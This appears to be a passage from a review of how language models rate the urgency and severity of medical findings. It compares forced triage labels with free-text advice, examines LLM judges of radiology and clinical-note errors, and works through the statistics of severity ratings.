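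One of the raters, GPT-4o Mini, had written the entries. Its sensitivity and specificity for intervention (94% and 91%) matched those of the five models combined, and the other GPT-4 models came close, so there is no sign that authorship helped or hurt. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing self-rating, but the resemblance is weak because the entries were fiction about an imaginary patient and made no claims that could be false. The study came partly from NeuroFlow, a company whose journaling platform supplied the prompts. Its results may not hold for real patients' writing.

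### From a patient's case to a model's own finding

The studies give some reason to trust a model's tag to show how urgent a finding would be if true. Models that can tell an emergency from a minor complaint in a patient's message can probably also tell a tension pneumothorax from a small effusion in a list of findings. The weaknesses should carry over too, so a developer should expect models to confuse "urgent" with "notable" more often than "critical" with "routine". The developer should also count how often the model uses each level before trusting a good score on any one of them.

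The percentages don't apply to ratings of individual findings, because a case describes a whole patient, usually with an age and a history, while a finding may be a single line. The reference standard also differs, because an emergency physician decides where to send a patient and a radiologist decides how quickly to phone a colleague.

More importantly, the raters in these studies could assume the case was accurate. The physicians who labelled the benchmark used only the information provided, and the models were told to do the same. The results therefore can't show whether a model would notice an invented finding. Pairwise comparison often works well for ranking patients, but it wouldn't help here, because a model with excellent judgement of urgency would still rank the invented pneumothorax above the real effusion.

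## Does an urgency label agree with what the model says in its own words?

The accuracy figures so far are for labels, which the model chose when a prompt asked it for a level. Patients and clinicians mostly read sentences, and a model can label a case an emergency while writing a paragraph that suggests calling the doctor in the morning. Much of the evidence on how far the labels and the text differ comes from a dispute over how to test ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026.

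### The ChatGPT Health study

For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added test results, vital signs or examination findings. Three physicians rated the 60 vignettes on the scale that AcuityBench later adopted, from A (monitor at home) to D (emergency department now). Half the vignettes had one correct level, and half had two acceptable neighbouring levels. The researchers entered each vignette in 16 variants, for 960 responses in total. The variants differed in the patient's race and gender, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care.

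The prompt required an explanation of up to 150 words, then one letter, then a confidence score. It required a letter even if the model would normally ask a question first.

On the vignettes with a single right level, ChatGPT Health was correct for 35.2% of level A responses, 93.0% of B, 76.9% of C and 48.4% of D. The error rates for A and D were therefore 64.8% and 51.6%. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark of triage advice for patients, quotes these error rates correctly.

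The headline under-triage rate of 51.6% represents 33 errors in 64 responses to just two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The asthma scenario produced 28 of those errors. When a peer reviewer questioned the small sample, the researchers added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection. ChatGPT Health got all 128 of those responses right. Pooling the six scenarios gives an under-triage rate of 17%, but that figure depends just as much on which emergencies the researchers chose. The same reviewer pointed out that the 16 variants hardly changed the answers, so the test was much smaller than its 960 responses suggest.

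Given blood results that met the criteria for ketoacidosis, ChatGPT Health wrote in one response that the pattern was most consistent with "early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis" and then chose C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In one asthma response, it called the patient's condition "unstable" and again chose C. In Mount Sinai's press release for the study, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Ramaswamy describes the model as identifying the warning signs and still advising the patient to wait.

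The letter and the written advice mostly agreed with each other in these examples. The explanations recommended medical assessment "soon" or "promptly", which is a fair description of C. Neither fit the diagnosis, because even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency. A program that checked whether the letter matched the advice would have passed these answers. To catch the error, it would have had to check separately how urgent the model's diagnosis was.

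ChatGPT Health also adds a banner to some answers that links to a suicide crisis line. In tests on seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses. For one patient who had thought of a method, it appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette contained no test results and in none when it contained normal ones. The triage outcome was the same in both versions, so adding the normal results would have changed an alert based on the banner but not one based on the letter.

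### When someone plays the symptoms down

The study's other well-known number is an odds ratio of 11.7 for vignettes in which family or friends minimised the patient's symptoms. It measures any change from the answer to the unmodified vignette, towards either more or less urgent advice, and only where two levels were acceptable. The answer changed in 8 of 240 responses without a minimising remark (3.3%) and in 32 of 240 with one (13.3%), which alone gives an odds ratio of about 4.5. The published figure is higher because the statistical model allows for differences between scenarios. Its 95% confidence interval is wide (3.7 to 36.6).

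According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care. If the remarks worked by reassuring the model, we would expect a larger share. Few of the changes were dangerous, since only 3 of the 480 responses to these vignettes fell below the acceptable range. In the urgent and emergency vignettes with a single right level, under-triage was slightly lower with the remark (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), but the difference could easily be chance.

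Minimising remarks may sway other models more easily. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran all 16 variants of the symptom-only asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes on two models. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 16 responses without a minimising remark and in 3 of 16 with one. The test covered only two vignettes, but the effect on Claude was large and both cases were real emergencies. Clinical notes often record a relative's opinion or a patient's reassurances, so developers should test whether such remarks change a model's tags when the findings stay the same.

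### A forced letter and a free answer

The main purpose of that paper was to find out how much of the ChatGPT Health result came from the prompt. In the title of the first version, from March 2026, the researchers blamed the format and "not model capability". They have since added a second experiment, which had the opposite result, and softened the title.

In the first experiment, a physician directed language models in writing 17 new scenarios. Five models answered them in the original study's exam-like format and also answered plain patient messages in free text. Two of the five, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then acted as judges and converted the free-text answers into letters. Accuracy was 63.6% in the exam-like format and 70.1% in free text.

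The effect was largest in the asthma case, where the researchers changed only the answer format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. With the same change, Gemini 3 Flash rose from 6 runs to 25 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 25. Both Claude models recommended emergency care in all 25 runs in either format. So for three of the five models, a developer who read only the label would have concluded that the model couldn't recognise an emergency that it described correctly in prose.

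This was good evidence that a format can produce a failure, but weak evidence about the original study. The scenarios were new, and the ketoacidosis patient was much sicker than the original one. The exam-like and free-text conditions differed in their system prompts as well as their answer format. The researchers also couldn't test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in their region, so they used ordinary models through an API.

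The second experiment fixed several of these problems. It used the original study's 60 vignettes, without the variations in race, gender and so on, and tested six models on them. A language model rewrote each vignette in a patient's voice without adding or removing facts, and a physician checked the rewrites.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Within the acceptable range | Emergencies under-triaged |
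|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Explanation, letter and confidence | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's voice | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's voice | One letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

Free text now did worst, and did so on the emergencies, where errors matter most. The last column covers only four vignettes, the same asthma and ketoacidosis cases as before, so its percentages are rough. In a fourth condition, the researchers kept the original wording but removed the answer format, and accuracy barely changed (80.6%, against 81.4% on the matching responses).

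Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest comparing their emergency rates with ChatGPT Health's answers to the same unvaried vignettes, where it under-triaged one of the four. This comparison makes ChatGPT Health look better than it should, because the product under-triaged the symptom-only asthma vignette in 15 of its 16 variants, all except the unvaried one. The replication shows that the 51.6% isn't a general property of current models, but it doesn't rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health.

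A peer reviewer had already raised a version of this criticism, suggesting that Ramaswamy and colleagues let the model answer freely. They kept the forced letter because it makes scoring reproducible and leaves less room for subjective interpretation. They acknowledged that it might hide the hedged advice a model would give in conversation, and that they had tried only one prompt template. They don't appear to have answered the replication publicly. Their worry about interpretation was reasonable, since much of the argument over the free-text results is about how to score them.

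### Free text usually conveys less urgency

AcuityBench, the larger comparison, tested 12 models on 527 cases that each had one correct urgency level. Linzmayer and colleagues asked each model for a label and also had it reply as it would to a user. GPT-4.1 then judged which level the reply conveyed. When the label and the reply differed, the reply conveyed the lower urgency 91% of the time. Every model over-triaged less and under-triaged more in its replies than in its labels.

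| Model | Over-triage, label | Over-triage, free text | Under-triage, label | Under-triage, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.2% | 4.9% | 8.5% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 6.8% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.1% | 8.0% | 4.2% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 2.5% | 15.4% | 35.7% |

GPT-5.4 was right on 77.2% of cases in both formats, but its errors changed direction. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on emergencies when assigning labels, but its free-text replies under-triaged about one case in six. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate at labelling, but its accuracy fell by about 13 points in free text, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 7. Whether free text improved a model's overall accuracy depended mostly on which kind of error it made when labelling. Pooled across models, free text was more accurate for levels A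 and B, and labels were more accurate for C and D.

In emergencies, replies that failed typically began with a mild recommendation, such as contacting a doctor or going to urgent care, and listed further down the reasons to go to an emergency department. A reply structured this way is good advice for a minor complaint.

A biased judge could have produced this pattern, so two of the researchers rated 132 replies without seeing the judge's ratings. The judge matched one of them on 74.8% of replies and the other on 83.8%, while the two researchers matched each other on 73.3%. On average the judge's ratings were very slightly more urgent than theirs, so it wasn't biased toward milder ratings compared with them. However, all three used the same rubric, which allowed a reply to count as D only if a clear emergency referral was a main recommendation, so the check can't show how a frightened patient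 would read the same reply.

### Why the designs disagree

The contradiction is smaller than it appears. Only the March experiment favoured free text on emergencies, and the follow-up on the original vignettes agrees with AcuityBench. The asthma case behind the most striking March result was also unusual, because GPT-5.2 and both Gemini models had already failed it in all five of their runs with the original-style wording and a forced letter. Changing the format could hardly have made their results worse. On the original study's symptom-only asthma vignette, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care with the forced letter, but its free-text answers were one level lower in both repeats. So the direction of the effect depended on the case, even with the same model and disease.

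The scale also has no option for same-day care, which falls between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "emergency department now". Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that every free-text answer counted as under-triage on the four emergency vignettes was a same-day recommendation that the judges had scored as C. Same-day care is still less urgent than the reference standard, but recommending it is a much smaller error than telling someone with an asthma attack to wait two days. A model choosing a letter has to fit same-day advice into one of the available categories itself, whereas the judge does this for free-text answers.

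A physician on the team reviewed 24 answers, chosen to include many hard ones. In a second pass over the 15 most contested, the physician always agreed with at least one judge about what the model had literally recommended. The physician disagreed more with the reference standard about what the patient needed, choosing a level within its range for only 6 of the 15.

Scoring rules differ between studies too. The AcuityBench judge and the judges in the replication scored each reply's main recommendation, while *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* classified each reply by the strongest advice anywhere in it. On that measure, 97% of 908 replies from four models advised seeing a professional, although a third of the patients' questions were low-urgency and needed only online advice at first. A model can therefore look too relaxed under one rule and too cautious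 under another. Even when two doctors used the same rule, they agreed only moderately to substantially (weighted kappa of 0.58 to 0.76, depending on which model wrote the replies). GPT-4o's agreement with the doctors ranged from 0.42 to 0.71.

The question also sometimes differs between formats. AcuityBench's label prompt defined D as meaning that the patient needs the resources of an emergency department. Its conversational prompts didn't include this definition, and for the health conversations and Reddit posts, which made up about four-fifths of the clear cases, they didn't add a question about urgency. A model that answers "what could this rash be?" may convey little urgency because the question wasn't about urgency.

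The replication also stopped after a single reply. According to a keyword count, about three-fifths of the free-text answers made going to hospital depend on something the patient was asked to check or report, such as a blood sugar reading. In a longer conversation, the patient could answer and get firmer advice in the next message. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want future tests to script the patient's answers in advance, which seems the obvious next experiment.

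Models may also arrive at the two kinds of answer differently. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) tracked features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, in small open models. Medical features were active while the models processed the patient's story in both formats, but not just before a model produced its letter. This fits the idea that the answer format influences the choice of letter, but doesn't prove it, because by that point a model may have condensed the medical content into a form that these features don't capture.

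### Checking the tag and the text

When a model labels the urgency of its own text, the label and the text are separate measurements of urgency, so validating one doesn't validate the other. Suppose a hospital finds that a model's labels catch nearly every emergency, then shows clinicians the model's written summaries. If the model behaves as Gemini 2.5 Pro did on AcuityBench, the summaries will understate some of the emergencies that the labels caught. If the hospital instead tests only the summaries and then uses the labels to trigger alerts, the alerts may go off for many patients whose summaries rightly conveyed little urgency.

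These experiments probably overstate the gap between a model's text and a tag it writes straight afterwards. The format comparisons used separate calls for the label and the prose, so some of the difference comes from the model changing its recommendation between calls. Within a single call, the model has its own explanation in context when it picks the tag, which should make the two agree more. They can still disagree, though. In the cardiovascular study, Claude Sonnet 4.5's risk categories often contradicted its own estimates.

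A reasonable check is to hide the tags, have clinicians rate the urgency each text conveys on the same scale, and compare the tags and the clinicians' ratings with an independent judgement of the case. The clinicians need a rule in advance for same-day and conditional advice, or they will each rate it differently. The independent judgement is essential because a test of consistency alone would have missed the errors in the ketoacidosis answers, where the letter and the advice agreed but were both wrong.

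## Can models grade how severe a finding or an error is?

A finding is severe if the condition could badly harm the patient, while an error is severe if the incorrect text could lead to harm. A mild finding can involve a severe error. If a model copies "small left pleural effusion" as "small right pleural effusion", a doctor could put a drainage needle into the wrong side of the chest. An extremely severe finding can also involve a minor error. If a radiologist calls a tension pneumothorax "large" and a model's summary calls it "very large", the error hardly matters because the patient needs the same treatment immediately.

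The invented pneumothorax from the first example has the tag "severity: high", which is correct for the condition. The error is also severe, since a doctor who believed it might put a tube into a healthy chest. The tag doesn't reflect the severity of the error, because a model can't grade an error it hasn't detected. But the model can estimate how much a statement would matter if it were wrong. Most research on severity grading is about errors, and the grader is usually a judge that didn't write the text.

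### Clinical notes, with and without a rubric

The conditional question comes from *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a study of software-drafted notes of medical consultations. It mainly tests whether judges notice omissions, which they mostly don't, but the researchers also needed to know how much each possible mistake would matter. Most of the possible mistakes came from models that read the transcripts and listed points where a note could plausibly go wrong, such as a drug dose or a tentative diagnosis. Other model calls then graded each one as critical, supporting or peripheral.

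Without written criteria, two successive generations of one model family gave the same grade to 66% of 171 matched items. Kappa was only 0.177 (95% CI 0.04 to 0.31), which implies that chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement. The disagreement was mostly in one direction, with one model grading as critical 37 of the 52 items that the other graded as supporting. Replacing one of these models with the other could sharply change the number of critical ratings even if the notes stayed the same.

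Fox and colleagues then wrote a rubric with examples of each grade and four steps:

1. If a competent GP or the next clinician would plausibly do something different because of the error, it is critical.
2. If the error removes a safety net or creates a hidden risk, it is also critical.
3. If it materially weakens the note as a clinical record, it is supporting.
4. Otherwise it is peripheral.

A grader who is unsure between two grades chooses the lower one. The grade depends on the consequence of the error, not on "the drama of the topic", so a missing drug allergy is critical, while a vivid symptom that has gone away may be peripheral.

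Using this rubric, two models from different families reached a kappa of 0.662 (95% CI 0.59 to 0.73) on 683 items. They agreed on 86.5% of the items. The agreement expected by chance was about 60%, almost the same as before, so the higher kappa comes from more agreement, not from how often the graders used each level.

However, the second comparison also used a different pair of graders and different items. The first comparison was harder too, because it matched items by meaning across separate lists, so the two models sometimes graded slightly different statements. When the researchers repeated that matched design with the rubric, kappa was 0.50 to 0.56, which is a fairer estimate of what the rubric achieved and still far above 0.177.

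The rubric also made the grades more severe. One model family graded 472 items without and with the rubric, and the share graded critical rose from 51% to 64%. Agreement between the models doesn't show that the rubric's threshold for critical is correct.

Two clinicians checked the grades on a separate set of errors from commercial products' notes. A clinician with no other role in the study graded 12 errors blind and matched the existing grade on 9. A physician on the research team regraded another 20 and matched on 16. Together they matched exactly on 25 of 32, and no grade differed by more than one level.

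The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because two grades on a three-level scale can be more than one level apart only if one is critical and the other peripheral, and peripheral grades were rare in the benchmark. The exact agreement of 78% is more informative, but with only 32 items the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 89%. The clinicians also applied the same rubric as the models, so the check shows that both apply it similarly but not how clinicians would grade the errors by their own standards. The researchers work for a company that sells evaluation tools, which is another reason for a larger outside check.

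### How radiology judges count significant errors

In radiology, a judge usually compares a machine-written report with a radiologist's report on the same scan. One method that later studies often use as a baseline comes from Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*. Its prompt contains both reports and asks for the number of clinically significant and clinically insignificant errors in six categories:

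- a finding that the radiologist's report doesn't contain
- a missing finding
- a finding in the wrong place
- a finding with the wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier scan that the radiologist didn't make
- a missing comparison with an earlier scan

The judge also counts the findings that match. The score is then

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

or 0 if nothing matches. Insignificant errors have no effect. Suppose a report has six matched findings, two significant errors and three insignificant ones. Its score is 6/8, or 0.75. If the judge mistakes the three insignificant errors for significant ones, the score falls to 6/11, or 0.55, even though the judge found exactly the right errors.

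The score therefore depends heavily on what counts as significant. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) prints the full prompt, which lists the categories but doesn't define a significant error, although Ostmeier and colleagues describe significant errors elsewhere in their paper as those that could alter clinical decisions. The prompt also includes the instruction "Evaluate only the findings that appear in both reports," which, taken literally, would rule out the first two categories.

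The GREEN model is a small language model trained on GPT-4's answers to this prompt. On 10,000 held-out pairs of reports, GPT-4 counted an average of 3.1 significant errors and 0.15 insignificant ones, so it rated about 95% of the errors as significant. This may be partly because a fifth of the pairs combined reports at random. A model trained on such labels gets few examples of insignificant errors.

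The validation of GREEN used 200 reports in which six radiologists had counted the errors. On average, two radiologists' counts of significant errors differed by 0.83 per report, and GREEN's count differed from a radiologist's by 1.02. However, the main comparison with other metrics used the radiologists' total error counts, which combine significant and insignificant errors. A metric can do well on that test without distinguishing the two. GREEN's plain count of all errors had a stronger rank correlation with the radiologists' totals than its score did (0.79 against 0.63).

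In a second test, radiologists chose the better of two reports on the same X-ray. GREEN's score picked the report they preferred 62% of the time and its plain error count did so 57% of the time, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance. Later work also suggests that GREEN is a decent way to rank reports. In *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026), it correctly ordered 73.9% of pairs that radiologists had ranked by the number of false and missing findings.

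Bologna and colleagues found that most judges counted too many significant errors in a chest X-ray report when radiologists had found fewer than six, and too few when radiologists had found more than six.

The researchers also tried more detailed prompts with examples of significant and insignificant errors, including one with a formula for the overall score and one with a rubric for it. Neither the formula nor the rubric reliably improved the correlation with expert judgements. For GPT-4.1 mini on chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.35 with the GREEN prompt, 0.29 with the rubric and 0.08 with the formula. On a dataset covering many kinds of scan, the rubric raised GPT-4.1 mini's correlation from 0.41 to 0.45 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.31 to 0.12.

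This is consistent with the results on clinical notes, because a rubric can make ratings more reliable without making them more valid. Fox and colleagues measured whether two models agreed with each other about single mistakes, while Bologna and colleagues measured whether one model agreed with experts about whole reports.

Examples graded by radiologists seem more promising. A prompt with ten such examples and descriptions of the error types raised GPT-4.1 mini's correlation on chest X-rays from 0.36 to 0.45, but made almost no difference on the other dataset. More reasoning often made the grading worse. With the GREEN prompt, Claude Opus 4.6's correlation with experts fell from 0.45 at the low reasoning setting to 0.20 at the high one.

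### When planted errors turn out to be harmless

Researchers often test judges on errors they have planted themselves, but those errors may not be as serious as intended, as the CT benchmark that Corbière and colleagues built for RadMatch shows. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote 100 reports written by radiologists, producing three versions of each and inserting up to seven errors per version. The researchers planned every error to be clinically significant. Two radiologists then read each version without seeing the plan, logged the errors they found, and marked an error as significant if it would change the patient's management or follow-up.

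The radiologists logged 1,582 errors and marked only 29% of them significant. Invented findings were the most common kind, and the radiologists graded 71% of those insignificant. An invented finding can be insignificant because many findings are benign and wouldn't change what a doctor does. Nearly all the errors they graded must have been planted, because they logged just 3 errors across 32 readings of the 16 versions without planted errors.

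The researchers made the plan and Claude carried it out, so the result doesn't measure Claude's judgement of severity. But it affects how to read tests built this way. Scoring judges against the plan would have given a perfect score to a judge that called every error significant and a poor score to one that agreed with the radiologists.

RadMatch grades severity in two steps. It first decides whether a difference between two matching findings is major or minor, using fixed rules where it can. For example, a difference is major if one report calls something abnormal and the other calls it normal. A language model grades differences in size and in free-text descriptions. The finding's tier then determines whether the error counts as significant.

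Three radiologists reviewed RadMatch's decisions on 60 studies, most of which had reports written by real report-generation models. They confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted, but kept only 75 of its 100 "significant" grades. They lowered the other 25, mostly to insignificant, and raised only 10 grades. RadMatch was therefore better at recognising an error than at judging whether it mattered, and it tended to overstate severity. The review may overstate RadMatch's accuracy, because only one radiologist checked each study and could see RadMatch's decision first. But radiologists often disagree about which errors are significant, so another radiologist might have kept some of the 25 grades that were lowered.

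The severity grades still carry some information. On the CT benchmark, RadMatch's count of significant errors had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the radiologists' counts of significant errors, compared with 0.38 for its count of all errors. Asking the same model for the number of significant errors in a single call did about as well (0.42). The choice of model also made little difference. Seven of the eight judges, which ranged from open models that run on local hardware to GPT-6 Astra, scored between 0.40 and 0.48, and the radiologists' agreement with each other was 0.40. A stronger model may not help much when radiologists disagree about which errors are significant.

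### Telling significant errors from harmless differences

*Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the boundary between significant and insignificant differences more directly, using 400 pairs of chest X-ray reports from an existing benchmark. In 200 pairs, the second report contained an error that clinicians considered significant. In the other 200, it differed only in harmless ways, such as a synonym or a negligible change in a measurement. Eight models listed the differences in each pair and graded each one critical, significant or insignificant. A pair counted as significant if the model graded any difference critical or significant.

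The study used two prompts. In the one-step version, the model listed and graded the differences together. In the two-step version, it listed them first and graded each one in a separate call. The table gives the share of pairs that each model classified correctly.

| Model | Significant, one step | Harmless, one step | Significant, two steps | Harmless, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.0% | 98.0% | 51.0% |
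| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% | 95.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0% | 57.5% | 65.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 97.0% | 53.5% | 96.5% | 45.0% |
| LingShu-32B | 99.5% | 64.0% | 97.5% | 5.5% |
| Hulu-Med-32B | 100.0% | 23.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.5% | 8.0% | 95.5% | 9.0% |
| MedGemma-4B | 49.0% | 9.0% | 67.0% | 67.5% |

Most models recognised nearly all the significant errors but also treated many harmless differences as serious. The medical model Hulu-Med-32B had a perfect score in the first column but not overall.

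False alarms matter more when most errors are harmless. Suppose that 29% of errors are significant, as the radiologists judged in the CT benchmark, that the one-step rates in the table carry over, and that every mistake on a harmless pair is a false alarm. GPT-5.1 would then catch 98.5% of significant errors, but its "significant" label would be right only about 41% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's label would be right about 70% of the time. These figures are rough because the two benchmarks differ.

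Splitting the task into two steps didn't solve the problem. It made GPT-5.1 much more tolerant of harmless differences but Claude Sonnet 4.5 much less tolerant. A developer who wants to grade severity in a separate call would have to test that approach on the specific model.

The specialised metrics had mixed results. GREEN correctly classified 53.5% of the significant pairs and 41.5% of the harmless ones, which is no better than guessing, even though Lu and colleagues chose its cut-off to suit the test. A metric that can rank reports by their number of errors evidently can't always separate errors by severity. CRIMSON, a newer metric trained using severity labels from GPT-5, correctly classified 75.0% of the significant pairs and 80.5% of the harmless ones.

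The researchers then tried to train the bias out of two small models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 4,000 training pairs, half with a significant error and half with a harmless difference. A clinician reviewed 400 of them and accepted 93%. The researchers first trained the models to reproduce the labels, then to prefer the correct severity grade over the opposite one.

With two steps, training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on harmless pairs from 9.0% to 70.5% but lowered its accuracy on significant pairs from 95.5% to 78.5%. The trained model's grades are much more informative, but it misses about one in five significant errors, up from about one in twenty. A hospital using the model as a safety check might therefore prefer the untrained version.

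With the one-step prompt, training raised MedGemma-4B's scores on the two measures from 49.0% and 9.0% to 75.5% and 80.0%. Some of this gain probably has little to do with severity, because the untrained model reached 67.0% and 67.5% with the two-step prompt alone. Neither trained model matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's one-step result.

The gains may also be specific to this test. Claude studied the test examples to write general descriptions of each type of error, then used those descriptions to make the training pairs. The researchers prohibited it from copying or paraphrasing the examples, but the trained models could still do worse on reports from elsewhere.

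### How severity changes a hallucination rate

Studies of hallucination usually count an answer as wrong if it contains any unsupported statement. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) examined how much the hallucination rate depends on that rule. Five models answered 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which mentioned something that doesn't exist, such as a made-up bracket system. Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained at least one hallucination, but only 65 (13.0%) contained one the researchers classed as clinically consequential. Most of those 65 described an invented treatment protocol as if it were real. The most common problem overall was a citation the researchers couldn't verify.

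| Model | Any hallucination | Clinically consequential |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 16% |

Allaf and Ozcan emphasise that the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 27 percentage points for any hallucination to 6 for consequential ones, and conclude that the models rank differently on the two measures. The second claim is weak, because only DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o swap places. The gap in percentage points was also bound to shrink once every rate was low. In relative terms it grew slightly, as Llama's rate was 1.4 times Claude's for any hallucination and 1.6 times for consequential ones. With 100 questions per model, the study had only a 56% chance of detecting a real difference of 6 points.

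The change in the overall level is more convincing. Most of the problems were with citations, so the 89.8% rate wrongly suggests that almost every answer is dangerous. It also includes 78 answers that counted as hallucinations only because a database lookup had failed, and without them the rate was 74.2%.

The 13.0% also depends on how the researchers defined severity. They chose a fixed rule that assigned each type of hallucination to a severity level, and no clinician outside the research team graded the answers. When they recalculated the rate under six definitions, it ranged from 11.4% to 43.6%. Just moving invented devices into the clinical category raised it from 13.0% to 24.8%. That change would be reasonable, since a clinician might plan treatment around a device that doesn't exist.

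The figure also does not describe everyday use, because 60 of the 65 consequential answers were to questions with a false premise. The rate on the other questions was 1.8%. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, since the rule for invented protocols applied only to questions with a false premise.

If a language model graded the severity of each hallucination instead, its threshold would have a similarly large effect on the reported rate. A judge that rates most differences as significant, like several that Lu and colleagues tested, would produce a rate much closer to the 89.8%. So a severity-adjusted error rate means little without a definition of each severity level and evidence that the grader applies those levels as clinicians would.

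### Why the most severe ratings are overstated

Developers often act only on the findings that a model rates most severe. Those ratings will tend to be too high even if the model's ratings are correct on average. A finding can get a very high rating because it is very severe or because the model overrated it, so the highest-rated findings will tend to include a disproportionate share of overrated ones.

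Let T be a finding's true severity, with mean μ and variance σ_T². Let the model's rating be R = T + e, where the error e has mean zero and variance σ_e² and is independent of T. Because the error is unrelated to the true severity, the covariance of T and R is σ_T². The variance of R is σ_T² + σ_e². If T and e are normally distributed, the expected true severity of a finding with rating r is

E[T | R = r] = μ + ρ(r − μ), where ρ = σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_e²)

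If the error varies as much as the true severity does, ρ is one half, and the expected true severity is half as far from the mean as the rating is.

For example, suppose true severity has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10 on a 100-point scale, and the rating error also has a standard deviation of 10. A finding rated 70 is 30 points above the mean, so its expected true severity is 55. If a developer keeps the 5% of findings with the highest ratings, their average rating will be about 69 and their average true severity about 55. The filter is still useful because these findings are well above average, but the 5% that are truly most severe would average about 61, so it must be missing some of them. The findings with the lowest ratings are, on average, more severe than their ratings suggest.

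A developer can estimate ρ by having two raters grade the same findings. If their errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between their ratings equals ρ. But two language models may well make the same mistakes, which would raise the correlation without making the ratings more accurate. If errors are independent, averaging two ratings would raise ρ from one half to two thirds, and averaging four would raise it to four fifths. Asking one model four times would probably achieve less, because an error it makes every time doesn't average out.

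The same arithmetic may partly explain why Bologna and colleagues found that judges counted too many errors in the better reports and too few in the worse ones. The researchers grouped the reports by the radiologists' counts, which are also noisy. A very low count often means the radiologist missed something, so even an unbiased judge would tend to find more errors in that report.

In the RadMatch audit, the radiologists lowered 25 of the tool's grades and raised 10. If the tool had called the right number of errors significant but made random mistakes about which ones, the radiologists would have raised about as many grades as they lowered. The difference suggests that, as well as random error, the tool's threshold for calling an error significant was too low.

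Invented findings make the problem worse than the formula implies, because the size of their error depends on the finding. An invented finding has a true severity of zero for the patient, so its whole rating is error, and invented emergencies such as the tension pneumothorax have the largest errors. A developer with limited time to check findings against the record should therefore start with those rated most severe.

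## Can models recognise a statement that a finding is absent?

Ratings of urgency and severity are of little use if the software doesn't know whether the finding is there. In the constructed example at the start, the model tagged each finding as present or absent, but a presence tag needs four values:

- **present:** the author states that the patient has the finding
- **stated absent:** the author states that the patient doesn't have it
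- **uncertain:** the author thinks it possible or couldn't tell
- **not mentioned:** the author writes nothing about it

The tag describes only the text, so if a model writes "no pulmonary edema" about a patient who has it, the correct tag is still "stated absent".

### When silence becomes a negative finding

Suppose a radiologist writes: "Small left pleural effusion. No consolidation. A nodule in the right upper lobe cannot be excluded."

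| Finding | Correct state | Likely tag if only two exist |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | present | present |
| Consolidation | stated absent | absent |
| Lung nodule | uncertain | either |
| Pneumothorax | not mentioned | absent |

That night the patient becomes breathless. A doctor who reads "pneumothorax: absent" will reasonably conclude that a radiologist looked for one and ruled it out, whereas "not mentioned" would prompt the doctor to look at the image again or call the radiologist. The wrong tag can also hide a later error. If a model's summary of the report wrongly adds "no pneumothorax", a program that compares the summary with the tags won't flag the error.

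If a report doesn't mention a finding, that is still some evidence that the finding is absent, because radiologists don't list every normal structure and would be unlikely to leave out a large pneumothorax. But a doctor can only weigh that evidence if the record shows that the finding wasn't mentioned.

This error can affect a diagnosis. *NSIDDx* (Singh, 2026) describes a tool that codes each symptom as +1 if the patient has it, −1 if the patient denies it and 0 if nobody recorded it. A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, first rewrites the case as lists of present and denied symptoms. In essence, a disease's score is the number of its expected symptoms that the patient has, minus the number that the patient denies, divided by the total number of symptoms in the disease's profile.

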